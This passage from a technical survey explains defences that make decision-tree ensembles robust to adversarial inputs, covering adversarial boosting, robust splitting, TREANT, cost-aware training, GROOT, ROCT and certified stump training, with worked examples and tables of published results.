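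To harden the boosted trees, they needed to attack every training image again after each new tree, and the MILP was far too slow for that. They wrote a faster search for ℓ0 attacks, which changes one feature at a time and always picks the change that pushes the score furthest towards the wrong class. It finds that change by symbolic prediction, which visits each node at most once, instead of rerunning all the trees with a value on each side of every threshold. Symbolic prediction follows both branches of a split, tracks what would have to change for the input to reach each one, and skips any branch that would require changes to two features.

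The toy fraud detector shows how this works. The payment has amount 0.52 and distance 0.40, and its score is +1.5. Symbolic prediction finds four possible changes of output:

| Required change | Where the output changes | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Amount below 0.50 | Two-level tree | −4 |
| Distance below 0.30 | Two-level tree | −3 |
| Distance at least 0.60 | Distance stump | +2 |
| Amount below 0.45 | Amount stump | −1.5 |

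The two-level tree has one more leaf, but the search skips it because reaching it requires changing both features. Lowering the amount below 0.45 meets both conditions on the amount and reduces the score by 5.5, to −4, which is the best result from changing a single feature. An ℓ∞ attacker would stop just below 0.50, but under ℓ0 the extra distance doesn't matter. For an ensemble with N nodes, the search takes time proportional to N log N, while the running time of the obvious method also grows with the number of trees.

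Each round of adversarial boosting then has three steps:

1. Attack all 11,876 training images, changing up to 28 pixels in each to make the current ensemble's score as wrong as possible.
2. Add the attacked copies, with their true labels, to the original images.
3. Fit the next tree to the combined set and discard the copies.

The budget of 28 pixels is the length of an image's diagonal, and changing that many pixels is not enough to make a 2 look like a 6. Over 1,000 rounds, the model was trained on more than 11 million attacked images, but on no more than 24,000 images at a time.

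Trees of depth 4 had been enough for the undefended model but gave too many errors in the hardened one, so Kantchelian and colleagues raised the depth to 6. The hardened model then misclassified four of the 1,990 test images (0.20%), and the undefended model misclassified five (0.25%). Because the difference is one image and they had tuned all the models on the test images, the result shows no loss of accuracy but hardly a gain.

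Fooling the hardened model required changing more pixels (the ℓ0 distance) than fooling any of the seven other models, including the support vector machine, which had been the most robust. But when changes were measured by ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance, the hardened model was easier to fool than the undefended boosted trees.

These results are approximate. The solver was still searching after a day on a six-core machine, so Kantchelian and colleagues gave it an hour per image, started it from the fast search's answer and used the best attack it found. A smaller change may exist, so the ℓ0 gain could be overstated. The losses under the other three norms are more certain, since a better attack could only make them larger.

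The choice of norm probably explains part of the damage. An ℓ0 attacker can set a pixel to any value, so the pixel's original distance from a threshold doesn't matter. Training on such attacks favours models that spread their decision over many pixels, but does nothing to move thresholds away from 0 and 1, where most MNIST pixels lie. The deeper trees can also contain more thresholds.

### The early trees stay as they are

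Chen and colleagues suggested another explanation in 2019. Boosting never revises a finished tree. Attacked examples generated in round 500 affect tree 500 and the trees after it, but the first 499 keep any badly placed thresholds. The first tree gets no useful attacked examples because there is no model to attack yet. Later trees can outvote the early ones, but an attacker can still exploit the early thresholds.

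Neural networks avoid this problem because training adjusts all their weights repeatedly, so an attack found late can still change any part of the network. This may be one reason adversarial training works better for neural networks than it did for Kantchelian and colleagues' trees.

Chen and colleagues say only that this may explain the 2016 result. They point out that their own method, which accounts for the attacker in every tree from the first round, did improve robustness under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on the same digits, with the same number of trees and the same depth. But their method also differs in defending against ℓ∞ changes instead of ℓ0 ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the early trees from that of the norm.

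### Training and testing under the same norm

A 2019 experiment by Andriushchenko and Hein helps to separate them. They kept the round-by-round procedure but used ℓ∞ attacks for both training and testing. In each round, half of the training data was clean and half was attacked.

The attack is a random search. At each step, it moves about half of the features up or down by 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range. It then clips the result to that range and keeps it only if the score for the true class falls. The attack takes ten steps per boosting round, starting from the change it found in the previous round.

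The table gives results for boosted trees of depth 4 on eight two-class tasks. Error is the error rate on unchanged test inputs, and robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy.

| Task and ℓ∞ budget | Error, normal | Error, adversarially trained | Robust error, normal | Robust error, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 27.0% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 22.7% | 26.6% | 55.2% | 46.8% |
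| cod-rna (genetics), 0.025 | 3.4% | 10.9% | 41.6% | 24.8% |
| MNIST 1s and 5s, 0.3 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 90.7% | 9.0% |
| MNIST 2s and 6s, 0.3 | 0.4% | 2.3% | 89.6% | 15.1% |
| Sandals and sneakers, 0.1 | 1.7% | 5.5% | 99.8% | 14.1% |
| Signs: 100 limit and roadworks, 8/255 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Signs: 30 and 70 limits, 8/255 | 14.2% | 16.2% | 31.4% | 26.7% |

The paper's appendix gives the normal model's exact robust error on cod-rna as 41.6%. The 37.6% in the main results counts only the errors the attack found.

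Adversarial training reduced the robust error on seven of the eight tasks, in some cases by a large margin. The error fell by more than 74 percentage points on the 2s and 6s, the digits on which the 2016 model had become less robust to ℓ∞ changes. Both experiments built their trees in sequence and left the early ones unchanged, so the early trees cannot fully explain the 2016 model's failure. The mismatch between the norms seems at least as important, although the two experiments also differ in their loss functions and ensemble sizes.

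The training that produced these gains also raised error on unchanged inputs on seven tasks, including cod-rna, where it more than tripled. The exception was breast cancer, where the results differed by one test case out of 137.

Tree depth also made a difference. Andriushchenko and Hein repeated the comparison with trees of depth 2 and 8, and across all three depths the robust error fell in 22 of the 24 comparisons. Both exceptions were on the task of distinguishing 100 speed limit signs from roadworks signs, where the robust error rose from 13.4% to 19.0% at depth 2 and from 6.0% to 8.4% at depth 4. At depth 8 it fell from 19.7% to 13.3%, but the normal model at that depth was poor, with an error of 8.7% before any attack.

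Other details of the experiment suggest that Chen and colleagues were right that the early trees are a weakness. The adversarially trained models for the MNIST digits still had many thresholds close to 0 and 1. Andriushchenko and Hein also used validation data to decide how many trees to keep. They kept between 1 and 40 in the adversarially trained depth-4 models, compared with 18 to 150 in the normal ones, so adding more trees apparently stopped helping early on. The diabetes model was a single tree, with no earlier trees to attack, so its improvement may simply come from being smaller.

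Adversarial training worked with boosted stumps only when each new stump's output was scaled down, to a tenth of its fitted value. This also fits the explanation, because scaling down limits the damage any one early stump can do. Even then, the error on unchanged 2s and 6s was 9.7%, compared with 1.7% for normal stumps. Andriushchenko and Hein concluded that adversarial training needs a better procedure for boosted models, or may not suit models built one step at a time.

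### Retraining on Square Attack examples

In July 2026, Rajhans and Khawarey tested a simpler procedure that avoids the problem with the early trees. They ran Square Attack on the training data with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 standard deviations, added attacked copies equal to a quarter of the original training set, and retrained the whole model. The training data for every tree, including the first, therefore included attacked examples. The drawback is that the procedure doesn't update the copies as the model changes, whereas adversarial boosting makes new ones in every round.

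They retrained a random forest and an XGBoost model, each with 200 trees, on each of two data sets: 10,000 web addresses, half of them phishing, and 82,332 records of network traffic from UNSW-NB15. They again measured accuracy under attack, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3.

XGBoost on the phishing data improved most, from 0.372 to 0.755 under Square Attack, and lost only 0.1 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. It still scored slightly below the undefended forest's 0.769, so choosing a forest instead would have helped as much as the defence did. On the network traffic, the forest rose from 0.184 to 0.340 and XGBoost gained 0.075. The retrained forest was still far from safe, with an accuracy of 32% at a budget of 0.167, where the undefended forest had been close to zero, and 7% at the full budget.

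The phishing forest's score fell from 0.769 to 0.720 after retraining. Rajhans and Khawarey think the training budget was too large for a model that was already fairly robust. They recommend tuning the budget but did not test a smaller one. Part of the drop may also be noise. They report no repeated runs of the retraining, and elsewhere in the paper the undefended forest scores 0.793 instead of 0.769.

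Most of these figures are less convincing because they come from the same attack that produced the training examples, and a model can learn to resist one attack but remain vulnerable to others. XGBoost may have gained some broader resistance on the network traffic, since its accuracy under HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the predicted labels, also rose, by 0.081. But HopSkipJump was much the weaker of the two attacks on that model before retraining. No one has computed the retrained models' exact robustness.

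Two other studies from 2026 report larger gains on easier tests. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used eight attacks to alter malicious network records until they fooled a neural network, then tried the altered records on fourteen other detectors, about half of them based on trees. The average share that passed as normal traffic fell from 41% to 3% with an ensemble built on LightGBM and trained on altered records. These records had a separate label, "adversarial", so the ensemble learned to recognise the products of these eight attacks. None of the attacks targeted the ensemble itself, and an attacker who could query it might do much better.

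*A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection* (2026) uses a generative adversarial network, a neural network that learns to imitate real data, to produce altered records of denial-of-service attacks. A random forest retrained on these records detected 100% of the attacks in one altered test set and 97% in a harder one. The reported scores imply that even the weakest model raised no false alarms on these sets, which suggests that they contained only attacks. If so, a detector that flagged all traffic would have scored 100% on both.

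### What remains unproved

Adversarial training doesn't produce a certificate. The loss on an attacked copy is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because a better attack might find a more damaging change. Suppose the worst allowed change would lower a training example's *yF*, its score for the true class, to −1, but the attack lowers it only to +2. With the exponential loss exp(−*yF*), the true worst-case loss is 2.72, but training uses 0.14. The example then has little influence on the next tree, although an attacker could flip its predicted label.

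The same problem occurs in a real model on the roadworks signs. For the depth-4 trees, the random search found errors on 5.8% of the test images before adversarial training and 5.7% after it, but the exact robust error rose from 6.0% to 8.4%. On the breast cancer data, the search found errors on 19.7% of inputs for the adversarially trained model, but the true figure was 27.0%.

For this reason, Andriushchenko and Hein argue that it is better to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and their method gave a lower robust error on all eight tasks. The argument depends on the bound being tight. They note that in neural networks, where the usual bounds are looser, adversarial training typically does better against attacks than methods with provable guarantees.

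A verifier can certify an ensemble after adversarial training, just as Zaro certified an undefended forest. The difficulty of the proof depends on the ensemble. For Andriushchenko and Hein's adversarially trained model of the 2s and 6s, the quick tree-by-tree bound certified 84.1% of the test images, close to the exact robust accuracy of 84.9%. That model had only about six trees, so few conflicts between trees were possible. Kantchelian and colleagues' hardened model had 1,000 trees of depth 6, and a day of computation was not enough to find the smallest successful attack.

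## Can each split be chosen with the attacker in mind?

Adversarial training does little about badly placed thresholds in the first trees. In 2019, Chen and colleagues proposed robust splitting, which accounts for the attacker when choosing each threshold. It scores each candidate split after an attacker has moved the training points to do that split the most damage, then keeps the split with the best worst-case score. It does this in every tree, including the first.

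### Scoring a split after the attack

A split tests one feature, which an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change by at most ε. Training points more than ε from the threshold therefore stay on the same side. Points within ε can end up on either side, and Chen and colleagues call them the ambiguity set.

Suppose there are eight training points with two features, and ε is 0.05:

| | Class 0 | Class 1 |
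|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.46, 0.48 | 0.52, 0.54, 0.80, 0.90 |
| Feature 2 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.75, 0.80, 0.90 |

Ordinary training splits feature 1 at 0.50, which separates the classes perfectly. But the points at 0.46, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.54 all lie within 0.05 of that threshold, so an attacker can push all four across it and reduce accuracy to 50%. Splitting feature 2 at 0.40 misclassifies only the class 0 point at 0.70, which gives an accuracy of 87.5%. No point lies between 0.35 and 0.45, so the attacker can't lower that figure, and robust splitting picks feature 2.

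Tree-building programs seldom use accuracy as their score. One common choice is information gain, which relies on entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a share *p* of the group belongs to one class, its entropy is:

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 for an even mixture and 0 for a pure group. Information gain is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the two sides after it, weighted by their sizes. The split on feature 1 has a gain of 1 before the attack and 0 after it, because the attack leaves two points of each class on each side. The split on feature 2 has a gain of 0.55 both before and after the attack.

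Let N₀ and N₁ be the numbers of points of each class at the node, and n₀ and n₁ the numbers on the left of the split. Chen and colleagues prove that if n₀/N₀ is below n₁/N₁, moving a class 0 point from right to left lowers the gain, provided the move doesn't reverse the inequality. The attacker therefore wants to divide both classes between the two sides in the same proportion. To find the most damaging moves, the algorithm tries every possible number of ambiguous class 0 points on the left, works out how many class 1 points would bring the two fractions closest together, and keeps the best pair. This is an approximation, because the closest fractions don't always give the lowest gain. With *n* points and *d* features, choosing one split takes time proportional to *dn*².

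Boosting programs build many trees on large data sets, so Chen and colleagues wrote a faster version for XGBoost. XGBoost's score comes from the first and second derivatives of the loss at each training point. With G and H for the sums of these derivatives, and L and R for the two sides, the score is:

S = ½ [G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − G² / (H + λ)] − γ

Here λ and γ are constants that discourage complicated trees. The faster version computes this score for only four arrangements of the ambiguous points and takes the lowest:

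1. Every point stays where it is.
2. All the ambiguous points go to the right.
3. All of them go to the left.
4. The ambiguous points on the left and right change places.

For feature 1, the fourth arrangement is the worst possible attack, but this is no longer true if the points at 0.48 and 0.52 swap labels. Each side of the threshold then has one ambiguous point of each class, and the four arrangements give information gains of 0.19, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.19. An attacker can reduce the gain to zero by sending both ambiguous class 0 points to the right and both ambiguous class 1 points to the left, which is not one of the shortcut's four arrangements.

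### Larger distances, sometimes at a high price

Chen and colleagues measured robustness by the average size of the smallest ℓ∞ change they could find that flipped a correct prediction. They searched for these changes with the exact MILP attack where feasible, and otherwise with the label-only attack of Cheng and colleagues. The table gives some of their results for boosted trees. The ijcnn1 data set is used for detecting misfires, and HIGGS comes from particle physics.

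| Data set | Attack | Distance, ordinary | Distance, robust | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all ten digits | Label-only | 0.072 | 0.373 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, all ten classes | Label-only | 0.049 | 0.156 | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| MNIST 2s and 6s | Exact | 0.064 | 0.315 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Diabetes | Exact | 0.047 | 0.114 | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| cod-rna | Exact | 0.034 | 0.054 | 96.5% | 88.0% |
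| ijcnn1 | Exact | 0.031 | 0.037 | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| HIGGS | Label-only | 0.014 | 0.022 | 76.0% | 70.9% |

The gains are largest on images, where robust splitting barely reduced accuracy. A threshold in the middle of the pixel range separates dark pixels from light ones nearly as well as one at the edge and is much harder to cross. On cod-rna, the distance rose by only 0.02 and accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points.

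Adding trees recovered some of that accuracy. With 20 trees, the robust cod-rna model was 81.0% accurate, and the label-only attack needed an average change of 0.077. With 200 trees, accuracy rose to 92.5%, but the average change needed fell to 0.058, hardly more than the 0.052 for an ordinary model of the same size. On MNIST, by contrast, the attack needed an average change of 0.330 against just the first 20 robust trees, ten times that for 20 ordinary trees. This fits the idea that fragile early trees weaken adversarial boosting.

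The label-only attack gives distances that are too high for both kinds of model. On the 2s and 6s, it found average distances of 0.168 for the ordinary model and 0.406 for the robust one, compared with true minima of 0.064 and 0.315. In this case the weak attack understated the improvement.

An average distance also doesn't show how many inputs are safe at a given budget, since a few very robust inputs can raise the average. When Andriushchenko and Hein compared these trees with certified training, they used robust error instead.

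Robust splitting also helped under other norms and in a random forest. On the 2s and 6s, it raised the average distance from 0.18 to 0.78 under ℓ2 and from 0.72 to 1.84 under ℓ1, although the trees were trained only for ℓ∞. For a random forest on the same digits, it raised the distance from 0.121 to 0.341 under ℓ∞. Using shallower trees did not have this effect, since on MNIST ordinary boosted trees of every depth that Chen and colleagues tried were much less robust than the defended ones.

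### A real attacker moves last

Robust splitting doesn't produce a certificate, and its score isn't even a guaranteed bound on the damage to the training points, for two reasons. First, the four-case shortcut can miss the worst arrangement. Second, both versions move the training points and then fit the leaf values to the moved points, but a real attacker acts after the leaf values are final.

A stump that predicts a number from three training points shows the difference. One has target −1 and always goes left, one has target +1 and always goes right, and the attacker can send the third, with target 0, to either side. The loss is the sum of squared errors.

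If the attacker moves first, the worst-case loss is 0.5. When the third point is sent left, the best leaf values are −0.5 on the left and +1 on the right. When it is sent right, they are −1 and +0.5, with the same loss. The loss is higher if the attacker moves after the leaf values are set. If those values are −0.5 and +1, the attacker sends the third point right, where its squared error is 1, and the total loss is 1.25. The best leaf values against an attacker who moves last are −2/3 and +2/3, with a loss of 0.67 whichever way the point goes.

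In general, letting the attacker go first can only make the loss look smaller:

max over moves of (min over leaf values of loss) ≤ min over leaf values of (max over moves of loss)

Finding the most damaging moves exactly would therefore not be enough to turn the robust score into an upper bound.

Splitting a leaf again during training can also change which route through the tree lets the attacker do the most harm. The earlier splits are then based on an outdated assumption about where the attacker would send each point.

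### TREANT: fitting leaf values against the attack

*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) addresses both problems. It fits the leaf values against an attacker who responds to those values, and it restricts later splits so that they don't make stronger attacks possible.

They also replace the norm with rules. Each rule specifies a feature, the range of values it applies to, how far the attacker may shift those values, and a cost. The attacker can apply rules in any order until a budget runs out. In a data set on income, for example, one rule lets a person add up to $2,000 to their capital gains at a cost of 50, and another lets them add up to four working hours a week at a cost of 100. Rules can describe changes possible in only one direction and changes to categories, neither of which fits naturally into an ℓ∞ budget.

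The paper illustrates the algorithm with seven training points, whose targets are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The attacker can change feature *p* by up to 1 but can't change feature *q*. The loss is again the sum of squared errors.

Ordinary training splits *p* at 1. The points with targets −2, −1 and 0 go left, where the leaf value is their mean, −1. The other four go right, where the leaf value is 2. The loss is 2. But the attacker can push the point with target 0 to the right, which raises its squared error from 1 to 4 and the loss from 2 to 5.

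**Robust splitting.** TREANT sorts the points into those that always go left, those that always go right and those that the attacker can send either way. Only the point with target 0 is in the last group. With *a* and *b* for the left and right leaf values, the algorithm minimises:

(−2 − *a*)² + (−1 − *a*)² + 4(2 − *b*)² + max(*a*², *b*²)

In the last term, the attacker chooses the worse side after seeing *a* and *b*. The loss under attack is lowest, at 3.7, when *a* = −1.5 and *b* = 1.6. The expression is convex for the usual loss functions, however many points the attacker can move. This means it has no false minima, so a numerical solver can find the answer without listing every combination of moves.

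When TREANT splits the right leaf again, it counts the movable point among the points there, because the attacker does most damage by sending it right. The best split, on *q*, groups it with one of the points with target 2. Their leaf has value 1, the mean of their targets, and the leaf for the other three points has value 2. But the attacker now does more damage by leaving the movable point on the left, where its squared error is 2.25 instead of 1. The loss under attack is then 3.75, slightly higher than before the extra split.

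TREANT prevents this by requiring that the attacker's previous choice remain one of the best after every new split, a condition called attack invariance. In this example, the movable point's squared error on the right must stay at 2.25 or more, so its leaf value there must be at least 1.5. With leaf values of 1.5 and 2, the loss under attack falls to 3.

Reducing the attacked point's error on the right below 2.25 achieves nothing, because the attacker can still get an error of 2.25 by leaving the point on the left. Raising the right leaf's value to 1.5 reduces the squared error of the other point in that leaf from 1 to 0.25.

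TREANT passes these constraints down the tree as the tree grows. Its guarantee covers only the loss of a single tree on the training data, so checking a particular new input still requires a verifier.

Calzavara and colleagues trained forests of up to 100 such trees on three data sets and compared them with adversarial boosting and with the robust splitting of Chen and colleagues. They wrote attack rules for each data set and tested every relevant attack the rules allowed, so the results don't depend on the strength of a heuristic attack. They also trained adversarial boosting with this stronger attack. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They trained and attacked each model with the largest attack budget for its data set.

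| Data set | Adversarial boosting | Robust splitting | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (census) | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine quality | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit card default | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

TREANT's advantage grew with the attacker's budget. At the smallest budgets, adversarial boosting matched or slightly beat it on the income and wine data. On the credit data at the largest budget, TREANT was 80.9% accurate, while adversarial boosting's 77.7% was no better than always predicting the majority class (78%).

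TREANT's trees were also less sensitive to a wrong guess about the attacker. Forests trained against an attacker with a small budget did nearly as well against the strongest attacker as forests trained for the full budget.

Calzavara and colleagues blame the poor results of robust splitting on the four-case shortcut and the lack of attack invariance, but other differences may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues designed their method for a symmetric ℓ∞ attacker, while these attackers follow one-sided rules. The comparison is also between a forest and boosted models, and ordinary forests usually withstood the same attacks better than ordinary boosted trees.

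### Features that cost more to change

TREANT's solver and its handling of rules make it slow. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Yizheng Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes attackers more simply, by limiting how far they can raise each feature and how far they can lower it. In its spam example, registering a new domain name is cheaper than renting a new server. An expert puts each change into one of four categories, from negligible to high cost, and the lower-cost categories get wider limits.

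If the attacker can raise a feature by *h* and lower it by *l*, points between *t* − *h* and *t* + *l* can cross a threshold *t*. The training program takes these points one at a time and puts each on whichever side makes the split worse. In the example where the points at 0.48 and 0.52 exchange labels, this method finds the attack that the four-case shortcut misses. Yizheng Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on every split considered in training on four data sets. The one-at-a-time method found a more damaging attack than the shortcut in 88% to nearly 100% of splits, and a less damaging one in at most 9%.

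The first tests of the procedure used an ordinary ℓ∞ budget and the exact attack to measure the average smallest change needed to alter a prediction. For boosted trees, this distance was on average 2.78 times that of ordinary training and 1.25 times that of the earlier robust splitting. On cod-rna, the new model, trained with a budget of 0.035 instead of 0.2, was both more accurate (89.6% against 88.1%) and more robust (0.066 against 0.056). Part of the earlier loss on that data set may therefore have come from training for an unrealistically strong attacker.

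For random forests, the distance was 3.52 times that of ordinary training. The paper gives the improvement over the earlier robust splitting as 1.7 times, but the four ratios in its results average about 1.5. The largest, 2.07, comes from a misfire detector that is robust partly because it rarely predicts the positive class. That detector was 92% accurate on data where the majority class makes up 90.5%, and its area under the ROC curve was only 0.75.

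The main test used 25 features of web links posted on Twitter, such as the number of domains in a chain of redirections and the distance between the servers. Yizheng Chen and colleagues used 295,870 links for training and 126,802 for testing, and trained models with 19 sets of limits. They then used a MILP to find the smallest weighted change that would evade each model, giving more weight to features that are harder for an attacker to change.

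The table compares two of these models with ordinary training and with the earlier robust splitting, which gives every feature the same budget. The last column uses one of the paper's four sets of attack costs. In this set, a given change costs twice as much in the low category as in the negligible one, and four times as much in the medium category as in the negligible one. The attacker can't make high-cost changes.

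| Training | Accuracy | Harmless links flagged | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| Uniform budget, 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| Uniform budget, 0.05 | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.133 |
| Uniform budget, 0.1 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| Cost-aware, limits 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and 0 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, limits 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03 | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 |

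The paper's headline result, a 10.6-fold increase in the cost of evasion, comes from the first cost-aware model, which also flags more than four times as many harmless links as the ordinary model. The second cost-aware model costs almost as much to evade and flags fewer harmless links than the first. It beats the model with a uniform budget of 0.03 on every measure in the table and on the other three price lists.

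However, the models trained with the two larger uniform budgets had a higher evasion cost than any of the 19 cost-aware models. Knowing the costs therefore improved the balance between robustness and accuracy but did not give the highest robustness. Wider limits did not reliably raise the evasion cost, which was only 0.034 with limits of 0.32, 0.16, 0.08 and 0. The comparison with ordinary training is somewhat uneven, since the ordinary model had 30 trees of depth 8 and all the others had 150 trees of depth up to 24.

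### GROOT: a formula for the worst moves

The usual scores for a split depend only on how many points of each class are on each side, so with two classes the attacker only has to choose how many ambiguous points of each class go left. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) uses this to replace the search over moves with a formula in an algorithm called GROOT.

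GROOT uses Gini impurity, another measure of how mixed a group is. For a group in which a share *p* belongs to one class, the impurity is 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)². GROOT averages the impurity of the two sides of a split, weighted by size, and looks for the split with the lowest average after the attack.

Let L₀ and L₁ be the numbers of points of each class that always go left, and N₀ and N₁ the totals at the node. The attacker sends *y* ambiguous points of class 0 and *x* of class 1 to the left. Vos and Verwer prove that the average impurity is a concave function of *x* and *y*, so it has no false maxima, and that it is highest wherever:

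(L₀ + *y*) / N₀ = (L₁ + *x*) / N₁

Chen and colleagues' algorithm approaches step by step the condition in which both classes are divided in the same proportion. GROOT solves for this condition directly. The solutions form a line, and GROOT takes the point on it that requires moving the fewest training points, then rounds to whole numbers.

For feature 1 in the first example, two class 0 points always go left and no class 1 points do, so the condition is (2 + *y*)/4 = *x*/4. Only two points of each class can move, so *x* must be 2 and *y* must be 0. The attacker swaps the ambiguous points, sending the class 1 points left and the class 0 points right, and the average impurity is 0.5, the same as with no split. For feature 2, the average impurity is 0.2 with or without an attack.

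The calculation takes the same time however many data points the attacker can move. It is exact when the attacker can move points from only one class, because the program checks the whole numbers on either side of the solution. When the attacker can move points from both classes, the result can be slightly off, because the nearest point on the line may lie outside the range of possible moves, in which case the program moves it to the edge of that range.

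GROOT also tries more thresholds than ordinary training, which only needs to consider those at which a point changes sides. With an attacker, the score also changes when a point comes within reach of the threshold, so for a point at 3.3 that the attacker can move by 0.2, GROOT tries 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5. Its training time still grows in proportion to *n* log *n* for *n* points, as in ordinary training.

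The user can set separate limits for raising and lowering each feature, as in cost-aware training, and can choose which class the attackers belong to. In spam detection, for example, only spammers have a reason to disguise their messages. Another setting, ρ, is the share of movable points that the attacker moves. A lower ρ suits cases where only some malicious users try to evade the model, and it trades some robustness for accuracy on unchanged inputs.

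Vos and Verwer trained single trees of depth 4 on 14 small and medium-sized data sets, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. They measured exact robust accuracy, which is quick to compute for a single tree. Across the data sets, it averaged 55.9% for ordinary trees, 74.9% for the four-case shortcut, 76.6% for TREANT and 76.9% for GROOT. On the spam email data set, it was 34.0% for ordinary trees and 87.4% for GROOT.

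Like the original robust splitting, GROOT fits its leaf values after moving the points and has no equivalent of attack invariance. It still did as well as TREANT, and the four-case shortcut was only two points behind. For shallow single trees and a symmetric attacker, the order of moves seems to matter less in practice than the theory suggests. The much larger gaps in Calzavara and colleagues' tests came from ensembles and one-sided rules.

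A few of these data sets are of little use for judging the defences. On Haberman's survival data, for example, the ordinary trees, GROOT and the four-case shortcut all scored 72.2%, less than the 73.5% from always predicting the majority class.

GROOT was about a hundred times faster than TREANT on average. In the version published in 2021, Vos and Verwer extended it to random forests and to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with training times of seconds to minutes. They report better robust accuracy than earlier methods on the tabular data, but only greater speed on the images. Gerlach and colleagues also studied the efficiency of such methods in 2025.

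### How close greedy training comes to the best tree

All these methods choose one split at a time, and this greedy approach can fail badly. Suppose a point belongs to class 1 when exactly one of its two features is high. No single split separates the classes, so the greedy criterion does not favour a good first split, even though a tree with two levels can classify every point. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2022) shows that both GROOT and TREANT fail on such data.

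Their alternative, ROCT, optimises all the splits and leaf labels of a tree together. An attacker can make a single tree misclassify a point exactly when some leaf within reach of that point has the wrong label. The program can therefore count the points that can reach a wrong leaf and choose the tree with the fewest such points, without searching for attacks during training.

ROCT writes this as a problem for a general-purpose solver. Some variables select the feature and threshold at each node, and others set the label of each leaf. For each training point and node, two yes-or-no variables record whether the attacker can send the point left and whether the attacker can send it right, and both can be "yes". A final variable for each point must equal 1 if the point can reach a leaf with the wrong label, and the solver minimises the sum of these variables.

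In the example with eight points, a single split on feature 1 at 0.50 gives four errors, because four points can reach both leaves. A split on feature 2 at 0.40 gives one error, and no other single split does better. The optimisation chooses the leaf labels together with the splits, so the attacker moves last and the order-of-moves problem disappears. When the solver finishes, it has proved that no tree of the given depth has higher robust accuracy on the training data.

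The solver may not finish, because the problem doubles in size with each extra level of the tree and the time to solve it can grow exponentially. In Vos and Verwer's tests, the solver proved that a tree was optimal only up to depth 2 on most data sets, and up to depth 4 on some. They recommend ROCT for data with up to a few thousand points and tens of features.

One comparison tested ordinary trees, TREANT, GROOT and ROCT on eight data sets, with three ℓ∞ budgets for each. The budgets were chosen using a limit on the accuracy that any classifier could reach. Each method had 30 minutes to train a tree. Average robust accuracy on the test data was 38.8% for ordinary trees, 69.2% for TREANT, 72.6% for GROOT and 73.5% for the best version of ROCT, which started from GROOT's tree and improved it. Without that start, the same solver reached 72.0%, slightly below GROOT. TREANT's result is low partly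 because it often ran out of time and was then scored as a constant prediction.

Vos and Verwer measured how far greedy training falls short by comparing GROOT's trees, on the training data, with optimal trees from a solver that ran for two hours. GROOT's robust accuracy was within 5% of the optimum in most cases and about 87% of the optimum in the worst case. The failures that are possible in theory were therefore rare on these data sets, at least for the shallow trees for which the solver could establish the optimum.

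Some of this agreement comes from tasks on which no method learned much. On the diabetes data, GROOT and the three versions of ROCT for which the paper gives separate results all had a robust accuracy of 64.9% at every budget. A tree that always predicted the majority class would have done about as well, since that class makes up 65.1% of the data. On the banknote data, which left more room for improvement, the best version of ROCT reached 82.2% at the smallest budget, 0.07, and GROOT reached 77.5%. At the largest budget, 0.11, GROOT was slightly ahead, with 64.0% against 62.9%.

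## Can the certificate itself be what training improves?

ROCT minimises the true number of training points that an attacker can get misclassified, but only for a single small tree. Andriushchenko and Hein had already done something similar for boosted ensembles in 2019. Their training loss uses the lowest score an attacker can force, which a verifier normally computes after training, so each new stump or tree directly improves the certificate.

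### Boosted stumps

The lowest value of *yF* that an ℓ∞ attacker can cause in a stump ensemble is a sum of separate minima, one for each feature, so a program can compute it exactly and quickly. The exponential loss exp(−*yF*) falls as *yF* rises, so the highest loss the attacker can cause is the loss at that lowest value.

Boosting adds one stump at a time and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Suppose the new stump returns *u* below its threshold and *v* above it. For each training example, the worst-case total from all the other features is a fixed number, R. On the new stump's own feature, the attacker has to choose a side of the threshold. Let A be the lowest total of *y* times the old stumps' outputs that the attacker can reach below the threshold, and B the lowest total above it. The example's worst-case score is then:

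min *yF* = R + min(A + *yu*, B + *yv*)

If the attacker can reach only one side, only that side's term counts.

For example, a fraudulent payment (*y* = +1) has an amount of 0.52, the attacker's budget is 0.05, and the other features contribute at least +0.4 to the score. An old stump returns −0.5 if the amount is below 0.50 and +0.5 otherwise. A new stump returns *u* if the amount is below 0.54 and *v* otherwise. The attacker can lower the old stump's output to −0.5 if the amount stays below 0.54, but the output is +0.5 if the amount is 0.54 or more. The worst-case score is therefore 0.4 + min(−0.5 + *u*, 0.5 + *v*).

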